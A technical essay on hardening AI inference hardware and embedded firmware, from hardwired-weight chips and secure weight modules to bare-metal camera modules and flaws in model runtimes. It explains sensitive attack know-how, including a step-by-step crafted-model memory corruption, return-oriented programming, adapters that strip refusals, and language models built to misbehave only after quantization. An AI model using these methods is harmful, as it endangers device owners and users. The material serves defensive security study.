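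Changing the model means making a new chip, but Taalas has made this cheaper. A factory builds a chip in layers, first the transistors and then several layers of metal wiring, and it needs a separate stencil, or mask, for each pattern. Taalas changes only two of the metal layers from one model to the next. Bajic says it takes two months from receiving a new model to having it in hardware. Kaitchup's newsletter article *Taalas HC1* describes the result of those two months as working cards that plug into a server.

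Once the chip is made, the base model is almost impossible for an attacker to change, because replacing it would require manufacturing another chip and swapping it into the server by hand. The best time to interfere is earlier, while Taalas still holds the weights as a file. If someone alters that file unnoticed, every chip in the production run will contain the altered weights, and no update can remove them.

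HC1 is not wholly fixed, however. Customers can set the length of its context window, which is how much text the model takes into account at once, and they can load low-rank adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that modifies the output of a layer. If W is the layer's fixed table of weights and x its input, the chip computes

output = W x + B (A x)

where A and B are two narrow tables supplied by the customer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typical W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. According to Kaitchup, they sit in rewritable memory on the chip, alongside the model's working notes on the current conversation.

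Adapters can change much of what Llama does, but the correction that two narrow tables can make is too limited to turn it into an arbitrary different model. Developers use them to teach a model a new subject or style, and an attacker could use one to plant a false answer to a particular question. Adapters may also remove a model's trained refusals to help with harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from specialists at RAND, several security companies and other organisations, points out that fine-tuning on relatively few examples can strip such safeguards while leaving the model's abilities intact. That warning concerns a thief with a copy of the weights, but an attacker targeting HC1 has no need to steal them, since Meta published the model and anyone can train an adapter for it elsewhere. The attacker would still need permission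 to load the adapter, and Bajic's announcement does not cover who may do so or how the chip would check.

Of the four changeable things, HC1 fixes most of the weights but leaves some weights, a setting and the state open to change. Taalas could remove the changeable weights by leaving out the adapter memory, but that would make the chip less useful to customers who want a specialised model, and they may be the ones most willing to buy it. The camera module has no such customers, so its maker loses little by allowing no adapters.

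Others may soon try similar chips. AMD, one of the largest makers of processors for AI, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Taalas. The purchase still needed regulatory approval. AMD plans to combine the technology with its own graphics processors (AMD, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD did not disclose the price.

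### Fixed function in the data centre

Taalas wires weights into the chip for speed, but doing so could also help keep a model secret. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes burned-in weights alongside two other ways of tying a model to particular hardware. A company can encrypt the weights so that only an approved chip can decrypt them, or it can make the calculation depend on tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip. With any of the three, copying a file is no longer enough to run the model elsewhere. This protection matters to a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and worries about theft, whereas the camera module's owner worries more about somebody changing the model.

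Gekker and colleagues propose protecting a model's weights with a secure weight module, a device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. Today's best protection relies on trusted execution environments, areas of an ordinary processor that hardware isolates from the rest. The group counts dozens of components around such an area, each of which could expose the weights if an attacker took control of it. The module would have no operating system, driver software or general-purpose instructions, only circuits that perform the steps of inference.

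Its memory would consist of a store that accepts the weights only once and a separate area for inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways between the two would let the calculation use the weights without copying them into the area that holds the answers. Another circuit would detect invalid operations and raise an alarm.

This resembles the fixed camera module, but the device receives its weights after manufacture. Before sending them, their owner would require cryptographic proof that the module is genuine. The group also wants the module's maintainers to be able to update its firmware, so part of the code stays changeable. They warn that a badly designed update process could leave the module vulnerable for a time. But because it is meant to protect a secret for years against government-backed attackers, they evidently consider being unable to fix a mistake more dangerous.

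Nobody has built such a module yet. More than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, interviewed for the agenda, ranked the module eighth in importance among its priorities. Their ranking is evidence that they are interested in the module, but not that it is feasible. Leading firms estimate that adequate resistance to tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the group expects the complete module to be several years away.

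RAND, a US research organisation, has applied similar reasoning to a whole building. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) started from the losses they wanted to prevent rather than from a list of known attacks. They wrote down every step a data centre takes to run a model, cut the steps and features it could do without, specified how the remaining parts must behave, then repeated the process. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone may carry in. The centre would also work intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding safeguards to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside".

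RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built centres with fixed software and "limited connectivity", a looser condition than no networking. Data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction, separate parts of the system. The design also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. RAND considers the centres buildable with existing technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most other users. It recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the case for the centres still rests on analysis.

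Much the same reasoning about missing functions applies to a doorbell and a data centre. The camera module has a rough equivalent of a data diode, because pictures enter only through the lens and the firmware takes no input from the output pin.

The guards, locked rooms and short visitor lists that can protect a data centre do not carry over to the module, which hangs on an outside wall. Any customer can also buy one and take it apart. RAND's designers can therefore plan to restrict physical access, but the module's maker has to assume that an attacker has it. The operator of a secure centre can also pay for mathematical proofs and special chips, whereas a difference of a few cents can decide which microcontroller goes into a doorbell.

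Narrowing the output does less to prevent copying than one might expect, at either scale. Gekker and colleagues regard copying a model through its answers as an unsolved problem, and suggest giving less detail in each answer, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. The fixed camera module already gives the least detail possible, one yes or no per picture. Yet the imitation model in the 2026 experiments was trained on 50,000 such answers, which total only about 6 KB.

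## Leaving out the operating system and its services

An operating system shares a computer's hardware among the programs running on it. The camera module runs a single program, so its maker can keep only the operating system services that this program uses.

| Service | What it does | What the fixed module has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Divides the processor's time among several tasks | One loop that waits for the next frame |
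| Drivers | Operate hardware such as cameras, radios and pins | Drivers for the camera and the output pin |
| Network stack | Turns radio signals into messages and back | Nothing |
| File system | Keeps stored data in named files | A model at a fixed address in flash |
| Memory allocation | Lends programs blocks of working memory on request | Buffers whose size and position never change |
| Command shell | Carries out typed commands | Nothing |

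An operating system is more justified in the connected module, which has to respond to its router while the neural network is still processing a picture. A scheduler makes that easier to program.

### One loop and one interrupt

When the fixed module powers up, its firmware sets the processor's clock, configures the camera and the output pin, and starts a watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip if it runs down to zero. Then it repeats four steps:

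1. The firmware tells the direct memory access (DMA) controller, the circuit that copies frames, to put the next one into an input buffer. The processor goes to sleep.
2. After copying the last byte, the DMA controller raises an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor run a short function. This function records that a frame is ready.
3. The main loop preprocesses the frame and runs the network's layers in order, keeping their half-finished results in a second buffer.
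4. The main loop compares the "person" score with the threshold, sets the output pin and returns the watchdog to its starting value.

The developer chooses the size of both buffers when writing the firmware. If the buffers don't fit into working memory, the build fails on the developer's computer, whereas a program that requests memory while running can run out months after the device is installed.

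The fixed size also makes frames safer to handle than network packets. The DMA controller copies only as many bytes as the firmware specified, whereas a program that uses the length stated in a packet without checking it may copy more bytes than its buffer can hold. In this case, called a buffer overflow, the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

The watchdog restarts the chip if the camera freezes or a calculation gets stuck, because the loop then never reaches step 4 and the timer runs out. Resetting the watchdog from a regular timer interrupt instead would be a mistake, because the interrupt could keep resetting it while the loop was stuck. The watchdog doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the firmware, since they can reset the timer themselves.

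### Between bare metal and Linux

A real-time operating system, such as FreeRTOS or Zephyr, adds a scheduler that runs urgent tasks on time. It can give full rights to its kernel, the core of the operating system, and limited rights to the tasks. But developers often use it as a library operating system, where they build its functions into their own program and everything runs with full rights. The program is then no better protected than a bare-metal one.

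Linux normally gives each program a private view of memory, which requires a memory management unit, a circuit that translates the addresses a program uses into physical ones. Microcontrollers generally lack this circuit, and most have far too little memory for Linux anyway. The realistic alternative to a bare-metal loop in the camera module is therefore a small real-time operating system, and whether it protects anything depends on how the developer configures it.

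### Which attacks go

The best evidence on which services introduce flaws is about Arm's Cortex-M processors, the most widely used family of 32-bit microcontrollers. In *SoK*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected public reports of flaws from 2017 to 2023 in chip makers' software, seven real-time operating systems and two encryption libraries, and checked by hand that each flaw affected Cortex-M devices. Two of the researchers sorted the flaws by type and a third checked the result. Their totals differ between the text and the tables, so the shares are more useful than the counts.

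| Type of flaw | Share of all catalogued software flaws | Does the fixed module have such code? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication code that fails to check its input | 57.78% | No |
| Communication protocols implemented wrongly | 11.38% | No |
| Device drivers that fail to check their input | 7.48% | Yes, for the camera and the pin |
| Other failures to check input | 6.59% | Possibly |
| Leaks through timing and similar side effects | 4.19% | Only if it does encryption |
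| Errors in encryption | 3.59% | Only if it checks signatures at power-on |
| Memory allocation | 2.99% | No |
| Errors in memory access control | 2.99% | Only if it uses memory protection |
| Switching between tasks or levels of rights | 1.79% | Not in a plain loop |

One flaw in the first row was that FreeRTOS accepted answers to internet address lookups without checking that they matched a request it had sent. An attacker could use this to direct a device to the wrong server. The fixed module sends no such requests and has no code to read the answers.

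The four rows that a plain loop leaves out add up to about 74% of the flaws. Communication code accounts for 69 of those percentage points, while memory allocation and switching, which belong to the operating system proper, account for less than 5. Most of the gain therefore comes from leaving out the network code, and a maker who removed the scheduler but kept the radio would keep most of these flaws.

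Many devices are in that position. Of the 1,797 firmware images that Tan and colleagues also examined, 82% ran all their code with full privileges and called a built-in library through an instruction meant for requests to a kernel. The library was often Nordic's Bluetooth software. These devices are bare-metal, or nearly so, and still accept radio messages from unknown senders.

The shares cover only flaws that people have found and reported, and researchers may search network code harder because attackers can reach it remotely. The choice of software could also have biased the shares, since encryption libraries mainly serve communication. But if we leave out the two libraries, input-checking errors in communication code still make up about 58% of the remaining entries.

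Allocation flaws are fewer, but Tan and colleagues list several systems whose allocators had integer overflows. When a program requests a block of memory, the allocator typically adds a few bytes for its own records. A 32-bit number can't exceed about 4.3 billion, so if the request is close to that limit, the sum wraps round to a small number. The program then receives a block much smaller than it requested and writes past the end. The module's fixed buffers remove these flaws because nothing requests memory while the firmware is running.

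If a device has no command shell, attackers cannot use shell commands or exploit the code that reads them. One real-time operating system had a buffer overflow in its shell that let an attacker run code with full privileges. Without a file system, the device also has no file-opening code that a damaged or malicious file could cause to malfunction.

Someone still has to write a driver for the camera, but the module can leave out drivers for hardware it doesn't need. Zephyr's USB driver, for example, had an overflow through which a connected computer might run its own code. The fixed module has no USB port, so it doesn't need a USB driver.

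### What an operating system would have protected

Operating systems also limit the damage a compromised program can do, which is one of their most important jobs on a laptop. A bare-metal module lacks this protection, which matters if its remaining code has a flaw.

Suppose the code that preprocesses frames has a flaw that makes it write past the end of a buffer when it receives certain pixel values. The buffer is on the stack, the part of working memory where a function keeps its temporary data. The stack also holds the return address, where the processor continues when the function ends. The overflow replaces this address with the picture's location in memory. When the function ends, the processor runs the pixels as instructions, which can rewrite the flash or set the output pin.

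Three protections could interrupt this attack at different points. A stack canary is a known value that the compiler places just before the return address. The function checks it before returning and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. A memory protection unit sets permissions for regions of memory. It is much simpler than a memory management unit and does not translate addresses. If the firmware marks working memory as non-executable, the processor will not run the pixels as code. Privilege separation runs most code with limited rights, so that a flaw in it does not give control of the whole device. Even if the attacker's code ran, it could not rewrite the flash.

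The memory protection unit depends on privilege separation. In *Protecting Bare-metal Embedded Systems With Privilege Overlays*, Clements, Almakhdhub and colleagues note that one bit at a fixed memory address turns the unit on or off on common Cortex-M chips. If all code has full rights, a flaw that lets an attacker write a chosen value to a chosen address is enough to turn the unit off. The hardware is usually there, since they found a memory protection unit on all but one of the more than 100 microcontrollers they looked at.

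Few of the firmware images examined in two studies used memory protection. Tan and colleagues found that all but 10 of their 1,797 images (99.44%) were bare-metal programs or had an operating system built in as a library, and ran all their code with full rights. Of the 1,797, 1,773 did not use the memory protection unit, and only one used stack canaries. Balgavy and Muench examined 756 Arm images that did not run Linux and found that most had neither an operating system nor memory protection.

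Neither survey is a random sample of products. Tan and colleagues extracted many of their firmware images from phone apps that deliver updates to devices, and 81% of the images were for Nordic's chips. A camera module with no radio has no such app, so it would not have been included. The figures do show that connected devices, which need the protections most, usually lack them.

Lack of care only partly explains why these protections are missing. In *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) studied a contest that gave student teams just over four months to build secure microcontroller systems and attack one another's. None of the 47 teams used privilege separation. Two used stack canaries, both with the tools' fixed default value, so an attacker who had read one unit's firmware could write the correct value back during an overflow. Four made the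 stack non-executable.

Two more teams tried to do so by setting an option that marks the stack as non-executable in the program file, and failed without noticing. On a laptop, the operating system reads that mark when it loads the program and sets the memory permissions to match. A microcontroller doesn't load programs this way, so the mark never reaches the chip. Of the 22 participants the researchers interviewed, 21 thought such an option would work. In this case, the missing operating system did leave the teams without a protection, because they assumed something would apply the setting.

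Other participants saw no point in limiting a program's rights on a device that runs only one program. One said that the team had no one else's code to guard against, and that a program without bugs would need no further protection. The first argument leaves out the maker's own mistakes, because an attacker who exploits one is in effect running someone else's code. The second is more reasonable for a device as small as the fixed module than for the contest's car keys and insulin pumps, which exchanged messages with other boards. But nobody can be sure that a program has no bugs, so it matters what a second line of defence requires.

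### Protection without an operating system

Tan and colleagues advise developers to start from project templates with built-in security features, or from a real-time operating system that has separate levels of rights. Another option is EPOXY, a compiler that Clements and colleagues built, which gives a bare-metal program limited rights from the start. The compiler analyses the code to find the few operations that need full rights, such as changing the settings of the memory protection unit. It inserts a request to raise the program's rights before each of these operations and an instruction to lower them afterwards. It also makes working memory non-executable and keeps return addresses apart from the data most likely to overflow. Developers mostly don't have to change their programs.

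Memory and speed are poor reasons to leave the protections out. On three sample applications, EPOXY increased running time by an average of 1.8% and energy use by 0.5%. On 75 benchmark programs the averages were 1.6% and 1.1%, though one program took 14.2% longer. The code of the sample applications grew by up to 3,390 bytes. That increase was 29% for the smallest application, a simulated door lock, but would be about 0.3% of the storage on a typical microcontroller. If the 1.8% increase in running time also applied to the camera module, each frame would take about 3 milliseconds longer on the slowest board in the 2026 experiments.

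An operating system with memory protection did worse than EPOXY in the same tests. Clements and colleagues adapted the door lock to run on the protected version of FreeRTOS. Out of 823,000 instructions, 813,000 ran with full rights, against 1,400 with EPOXY. A FreeRTOS task that needed full rights for one operation had to run with them throughout. The FreeRTOS version also needed 30 KB of working memory instead of 2 KB. The researchers were comparing their own tool with someone else's, and they describe the protected version as poorly maintained at the time, so a current release might do better. Still, the result shows that adding an operating system with memory protection does not guarantee that most of the program runs with limited rights.

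Other designs have similar overhead when the developer can rebuild the program. *uSFI* isolates parts of the firmware from one another, with or without FreeRTOS, and it slows the program by at most 1.1% and adds at most 10% more code. Adding protection to compiled firmware without its source code has a higher overhead, and *uIPS* reports an average of 31% extra running time. The camera module's maker has the source code for its own firmware but may not have it for a library that a chip maker supplies in compiled form.

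These protections can fail too. *Challenges in Designing Exploit Mitigations for Deeply Embedded Systems* (2020) criticises EPOXY because an attacker who controls the order of execution could jump to one of the inserted requests, obtain full rights and carry out the operation that follows. Non-executable memory doesn't stop this attack, because it reuses existing code. Operating systems have the same difficulty where programs request kernel services. Zephyr checked that the number of the requested service was not too large but didn't check whether it was negative, so a program could gain full rights by supplying a negative number.

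For the camera module, the protections would do more to prevent lasting damage than to prevent wrong answers. If an attacker took over the preprocessing code, limited rights could stop them from rewriting the threshold or the model in flash, so a restart would end their control. But the same program must be able to set the output pin, so until the power was cut, the attacker could probably use the maker's own pin-setting code to report that the garden was empty.

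### When the accelerator works for the wrong program

Having no operating system can also remove a problem caused by sharing hardware. Many phones, cameras and industrial computers have an AI accelerator, a circuit that performs a neural network's arithmetic faster than the main processor. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) tested accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. On six of the seven, an ordinary app could make the accelerator perform privileged operations on its behalf. They estimate that the problem affects more than 128 chip models and 100 million devices.

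Security researchers describe this as a confused deputy, a program or component that someone tricks into misusing its own rights. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition with four conditions:

1. The user does not have a certain right.
2. The deputy does have it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. Because of this request, the deputy exercises the right.

On a device running Linux, the user is an app and the deputy is the accelerator. The operating system prevents the app from reading the memory of other apps or of the kernel. But to save time, the app writes its commands, including the addresses of the data to process, into memory shared with the accelerator. Danduri, in *Speed Kills*, a talk with the same title as the paper, explains that the accelerator uses one memory map for all programs and cannot tell which program sent a command. An app can therefore give it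 another program's address, and the accelerator will read or write there.

Danduri and Machiry propose checking addresses as they are used, which slowed the system by about 15% in a simulator. The operating system's own checks can also be flawed. In *Security Lessons from Auditing the Linux accel/ethosu Driver*, Bilal (2026) audited the Linux driver for one such accelerator, which led to seven fixes that year. The flaws included arithmetic overflows and too little checking of the commands and memory addresses that programs supply.

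Some microcontrollers also have an accelerator, and the maker could use such a chip in the fixed module. The first condition would then fail, because the device's only program already has all the rights. An attacker who had taken over that program would gain nothing by tricking the accelerator.

The passer-by in front of the lens could also count as the user, though less obviously, because they have no right to change the module's memory and every picture they appear in is a kind of request. However, the maker's tools generate the accelerator's commands, including all memory addresses, when they build the firmware. A picture supplies only the numbers that the accelerator multiplies, so it cannot make the accelerator access a different part of memory. To do that, the passer-by would need a flaw that let the contents of a frame alter the commands.

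This argument changes if the maker adopts privilege separation, which gives part of the firmware limited rights. An attacker confined to that part could use the accelerator or the DMA controller to reach memory that the part cannot access directly. The memory protection unit checks the processor's memory accesses, but Tan and colleagues note that most Cortex-M chips have no equivalent check on other circuits that access memory. The attacker could, for example, instruct the DMA controller to copy data into a forbidden region. The maker should therefore let only privileged code give instructions to these circuits.

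A device may also run a second program that its maker has forgotten. Many newer microcontrollers contain two processors, each with its own firmware, and one of them often runs the radio. *Pitfalls for Security Isolation in Multi-CPU Systems* (Hoffmann, 2026) reports weak isolation between the processors in chips from more than half of the ten largest microcontroller makers. With weak isolation, a flaw in the radio's firmware could expose the memory that holds the pictures, even if the device maker's own code ran bare-metal and never used the network. For the fixed module, a chip with one processor and no radio avoids this risk.

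## Leaving out code and model loading

An operating system also starts programs. When somebody opens an app on a phone, the system copies the app's instructions from storage into working memory and runs them. This is dynamic code loading, in which a device runs instructions its maker did not build into the firmware. Plug-ins, scripts and downloaded libraries work the same way. An attacker who can choose what a device loads doesn't need a flaw in the firmware, because the loader runs hostile instructions the same way it runs any others.

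The fixed camera module has no loader, so these attacks cannot work against it. It can run only the instructions that were in its flash when it left the factory. The model is harder to classify, because it looks like data but can act much like a program.

### Why a model file works like a program

A model file holds the weights, the list of operations to perform, the size of each layer's input and output, and the place where each layer's weights begin. An interpreter is a program that reads this file on the device and carries out the operations. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2021) describes the interpreter Google built for microcontrollers. The interpreter's code never changes, but the model file determines which operations it runs, in what order and on how much memory.

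Suppose an attacker gets a forged file into the connected camera module. The file might describe a detector that never reports anyone. It might list so many layers that the watchdog restarts the chip before it finishes the first frame, and because the file is in flash, this would happen again after every restart. It might also contain sizes that the interpreter's programmers did not expect, which could let the attacker exploit a flaw in the interpreter and take over the chip. Making working memory non-executable prevents none of this, because the processor runs the maker's interpreter, which only reads the file.

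The maker can limit what a forged file can do by leaving operations out of the firmware. TensorFlow, Google's software for training models, had more than 1,400 operations when David and colleagues wrote, and the version for phones supported about 130. A developer using the microcontroller version includes only the operations the product needs, perhaps half a dozen for a person detector. A forged file cannot use the missing operations, though it can combine the remaining ones in any way.

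### What a compiler takes off the device

Before the interpreter can process its first frame, it does four jobs:

1. It parses the file, following positions stored there to find the layers, their sizes and their weights.
2. It looks up each listed operation and finds the matching function in the firmware.
3. It checks the sizes of each layer's input and output and works out how much memory the layer needs.
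4. It plans where each layer's results will go in the arena, a block of working memory that the developer has set aside.

The planner saves memory by reusing space. Suppose the picture takes up 27,648 bytes, the first layer's output 18,432 and the second layer's output 9,216. The picture and the first output must be in memory at the same time, but the chip has finished with the picture when it starts writing the second output. The planner places the items from largest to smallest, each in the first gap that is big enough and free at the right time. The second output therefore goes where the picture was, and the arena needs 46,080 bytes instead of 55,296. All these positions depend on sizes in the file.

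The alternative is ahead-of-time compilation. Before the device ships, a tool on the developer's computer does the same jobs once and turns the model into an ordinary program.

| Job | With an interpreter | With a fully compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| File parsing | The device reads the file at every power-on | The device has no file to read |
| Operator lookup | The device matches operations to functions | The program calls each function directly |
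| Shape checks | The device compares sizes from the file | A mismatch stops the build |
| Memory planning | The device works out the positions | The positions are constants in the program |

Compiling a model instead of interpreting it makes little difference to speed. When David and colleagues ran a person detector on a 96 MHz chip, one picture took about 4.86 million processor cycles (51 milliseconds), of which the interpreter used about 4,800 (0.05 milliseconds). They chose an interpreter mainly so that models could be updated on devices already in use. With an interpreter, a maker can replace one file or one area of memory, whereas changing a compiled model means replacing the whole program. A maker who never intends to change the model does not need this ability.

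A "compiled" model can still involve loading. *TinyIREE* (Liu, Brehler and colleagues, 2022) describes a compiler for small devices that produces both machine code for the layers and a series of commands that set up memory and run the layers in order. The developer can store the commands as compact bytecode that a small interpreter reads on the device, or turn them into C source code that becomes part of the firmware. The machine code can be a static library, which the build tools merge into the firmware, or a dynamic library, which the device loads while running.

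Only combining the C commands with the static library leaves nothing to load. On a common type of Arm microcontroller, dropping the bytecode interpreter also saves about 15 KB. The dynamic library is riskier than an ordinary model file because it contains machine code, so anyone who replaces it can run any instructions they like without first finding a flaw.

Even the version with nothing to load may not have fixed sizes throughout. The compiler accepts models whose array sizes are unknown until the program runs, and its usual support library requests memory on the device. Liu and colleagues note that embedded systems can do without that library. To get fixed sizes throughout, the camera module's maker would have to leave out the library, use a model with fixed sizes and check the generated code.

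### A crafted model, step by step

In February 2022 the maintainers of TensorFlow disclosed a flaw, CVE-2022-23561, in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other larger devices. GitHub's *GHSA-9c78-vcq7-7vxq* (2022) describes how a crafted model could make the library write outside an array and overwrite a list that the memory allocator depends on. Under certain conditions, the attacker could then write to any memory address. Wang Xuan of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it in version 2.8.0 and three older versions. OSV's *CVE-2022-23561* (2022), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

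An attack of this kind could work as follows, with sizes invented for the example:

1. The file gives a layer's output 8 places. Elsewhere it lists the places to fill, and one of them is number 40.
2. The library asks the allocator for a block with room for 8 values.
3. The layer's code writes to place 40 without comparing it with 8, so the value lands in another block.
4. That block is free. The allocator keeps track of free blocks by storing in each one the address of the next, and the stray value replaces this address.
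5. When the library later asks for memory, the allocator follows the false address and supplies whatever is there as a free block.
6. The library copies data from the model file into it. The attacker has now put chosen values at a chosen address.

The numbers in the file are each acceptable alone but dangerous in combination. Keys's 2026 conference talk, *AI Security at Scale*, describes the same pattern in several programs that run models, where a file can parse successfully although its fields contradict one another. Tenable's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) records a related flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running language models. The program multiplies the dimensions in a model file to find how much memory an array needs. If the product is too large for the number format, it wraps round to a small value, such as 4 MB, much as in the allocator flaws that Tan and colleagues listed.

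The 2022 advisory does not cover the microcontroller version of TensorFlow Lite, and step 4 would work differently there. The interpreter takes memory from the arena only at power-on, so it doesn't need a list of free blocks. But the upper end of the arena holds a record for each array, including the address of its data. A write that ran past the upper end of a layer's buffer could reach one of these records, and a later layer might then write its results to an address the attacker chose.

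If the maker compiles the camera module's model with constant array sizes, the attack fails at step 1. The attacker cannot supply a size or a position, because the device accepts no file and the compiler has put these numbers into the instructions. A picture supplies 27,648 values, but the program only multiplies and adds them and never uses them as lengths or positions. Some layers use a calculated value as a position, for example to look up a row in a table. These layers need a check on that value even in a compiled program, but a small person detector can do without them.

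The faulty routine may still be in the firmware, since compiled programs often call the same library functions as interpreters. Because the positions are constants, the routine writes outside its array either on every frame or never. If it does so on every frame, the maker will probably notice the memory damage during testing. If it never does, no picture can trigger the flaw. The danger returns if the maker reuses the library for a model with different sizes, or later lets someone else supply the model.

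A maker can get much of this protection while keeping the interpreter. David and colleagues explain that developers can turn the model file into an array in the firmware's source code. The parser and the planner stay on the chip but read only the maker's file. Compilation gives more protection where an attacker can rewrite the model but not the code, for example because the signature check at power-on covers only the code. The interpreter would then parse a forged file. A compiled program would give wrong answers from forged weights, but its array sizes would stay the same.

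### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

Attackers can target a program that runs models without using a hostile model. llama.cpp is a free program, written in C and C++, that runs language models on ordinary computers and phones, and many other products contain it. Tokarev and Itach presented ten flaws in it at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2026 (*Breaking Local AI Runtimes*).

| What the attacker needs | Flaws | What goes wrong |
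|---|---|---|
| A hostile model file | 2 | A crash; a block of memory that is too small |
| A network request | 3 | A read outside a buffer; two uses of memory already given back |
| Only a prompt | 0 | |
| Write access to saved sessions | 2 | A write and a read outside a buffer |
| Control over values that an app passes to the library | 1 | A block of memory that is too small |
| Faulty memory handling in an Android app | 2 | Memory given back by the wrong method, or while still in use |

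Both flaws that a model file can trigger are in the code that connects llama.cpp to Android apps. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Null Pointer Dereference DoS via llama-android.cpp* describes the milder one, which crashes the app when it tries to use a model that failed to load. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Integer Overflow via new_1batch() in llama-android.cpp* describes the more serious one, in which the code reserves too little memory because it multiplies a number from the file without checking for overflow. Another part of the app could also supply that number, so triggering this flaw does not require a hostile model.

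A single setting in a request can trigger one of the network flaws. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) describes a request that contains the lowest value a 32-bit integer can hold and makes the server read memory before the start of a buffer. The other two flaws occur only if the server's operator has turned on a feature that unloads the model when the server is idle. One part of the server checks that the model is loaded and begins reading a long request. Meanwhile, the main loop treats the server as idle and frees the model's memory. The first part then reads the freed memory, which another request may have filled.

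Tokarev and Itach filled that memory with their own data about once in 100 attempts, which made the server read from an address they chose. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* lists running arbitrary code as a possible result. The researchers ran arbitrary code only on Android, and they write that doing so on the server would take further steps.

An attacker must already be able to write files on the machine to exploit the two flaws in saved sessions, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630*. NVD's *CVE-2026-43627* describes another unchecked multiplication, of values that a program passes to the library. In the Android code, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Double Free via llama-android.cpp* reports a bug that needs no unusual data, because the code allocates memory with one method and frees it with an incompatible one.

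None of the ten can be triggered by a prompt alone, but OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* records an earlier flaw that could be, in the code that splits text into the units a language model reads. The code mixed signed and unsigned numbers when it compared sizes, so a very large length could look negative and pass the check, and crafted text could then overflow a buffer. A prompt is the nearest equivalent to a picture in front of the camera module's lens, although, unlike a frame, it can vary in length.

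None of the ten flaws could occur in the fixed module, because it accepts no models or requests, saves no sessions and never frees memory. Leaving out only model loading would achieve much less, since a connected product that ran llama.cpp with a frozen model would still have at least the three network flaws. The proportions may differ in other programs, because Tokarev and Itach deliberately searched three places: the link to Android, the server's handling of the loaded model, and the reading of model files. They began reporting flaws in July 2025, and five of the ten were still unpatched on 1 June 2026.

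### Attacks that load nothing

An attacker can do a lot with the instructions already on a device. Many systems follow the rule that memory is never both writable and executable, and a microcontroller's memory protection unit can enforce this for its working memory. The rule keeps the processor from running instructions that an attacker supplies, but it does not restrict the order in which the processor runs the maker's instructions.

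Return-oriented programming, a form of code-reuse attack, exploits this. An attacker who can overflow a buffer on the stack replaces the return address with a series of addresses, each pointing to a gadget that ends with a return. One gadget might load a number from the stack, and another might store that number in memory. Each return takes the next address and starts the next gadget. The addresses work as a program, much like the list of operations in a model file. They are only data, so the attack never breaks the rule about writable and executable memory.

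Tokarev and Itach used a related method on a phone. They had no memory that was both writable and executable, so they filled memory with fake objects that led the program from one of its existing functions to another, until it ran a function they had chosen. They also had to find the library, which Android loads at an unpredictable address. The fixed module's firmware would normally be at the same addresses in every unit, so an attacker who found a flaw in the code that handles frames could use one series of addresses against every module sold.

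Leaving out the interpreter and the loader reduces the code available for a code-reuse attack, although Brown and Pande's work on trimmed programs showed that a lower gadget count is weak evidence of safety. Locking the flash helps more directly, because the attacker's changes are then lost when the power is cut.

### A bad model stays bad

Freezing a model also preserves any earlier tampering, as it would with Taalas's chips. Somebody might have added misleading pictures to the training data or altered the weights before the maker built the firmware, and the compiler would turn that model into a fixed program just as it would any other.

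Testing helps only if the maker tests the version of the model that the device runs. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked the quantization methods that llama.cpp uses by building models whose malicious behaviour appears only after quantization. Such attacks are possible because rounding maps a range of weights to the same integer. With a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.09 and 0.11 becomes 5. An attacker can first find integers that make the model misbehave, then move each full-precision weight within its interval until the full-precision model behaves well. Quantization removes these adjustments and restores the bad behaviour.

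These experiments were on language models. The 8-bit format common on microcontrollers has narrower intervals than the 4-bit formats popular for language models, so an attacker has less room to hide anything. The camera module's maker should still test the integer version that will ship, though a test on ordinary pictures probably wouldn't reveal a detector that fails only when someone wears a particular hat.

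Compilation also moves file parsing to the developer's computer, where a crafted model can still do harm. GitHub lists Python packages, which developers install on their own machines, as the software affected by CVE-2022-23561. If the maker starts from a model that someone else published, a malicious file could compromise the computer that builds the firmware, and the attacker could then alter the code for every unit. The maker should treat a downloaded model as untrusted even if the finished device will never load one.

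### The case for loadable code

Some products need to run code from several organisations. A factory might want one small computer on a machine to run the manufacturer's monitoring program, a maintenance company's fault detector and the factory's own energy meter. If all three are part of one firmware image, updating any one of them means rebuilding the whole image, and a mistake in one program can affect the others.

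*TinyContainer* (Buil, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to load such programs onto a microcontroller and restrict what each can do. Each program arrives in a container that holds its code in WebAssembly, an instruction format designed to keep a program within its own memory. The container comes with signed information about its limits. The developer signs the code, the service provider signs the data, the manager of the installation signs the settings, and the device's owner signs a list of permitted functions. When the program tries to use a sensor or another service, TinyContainer checks whether it has permission.

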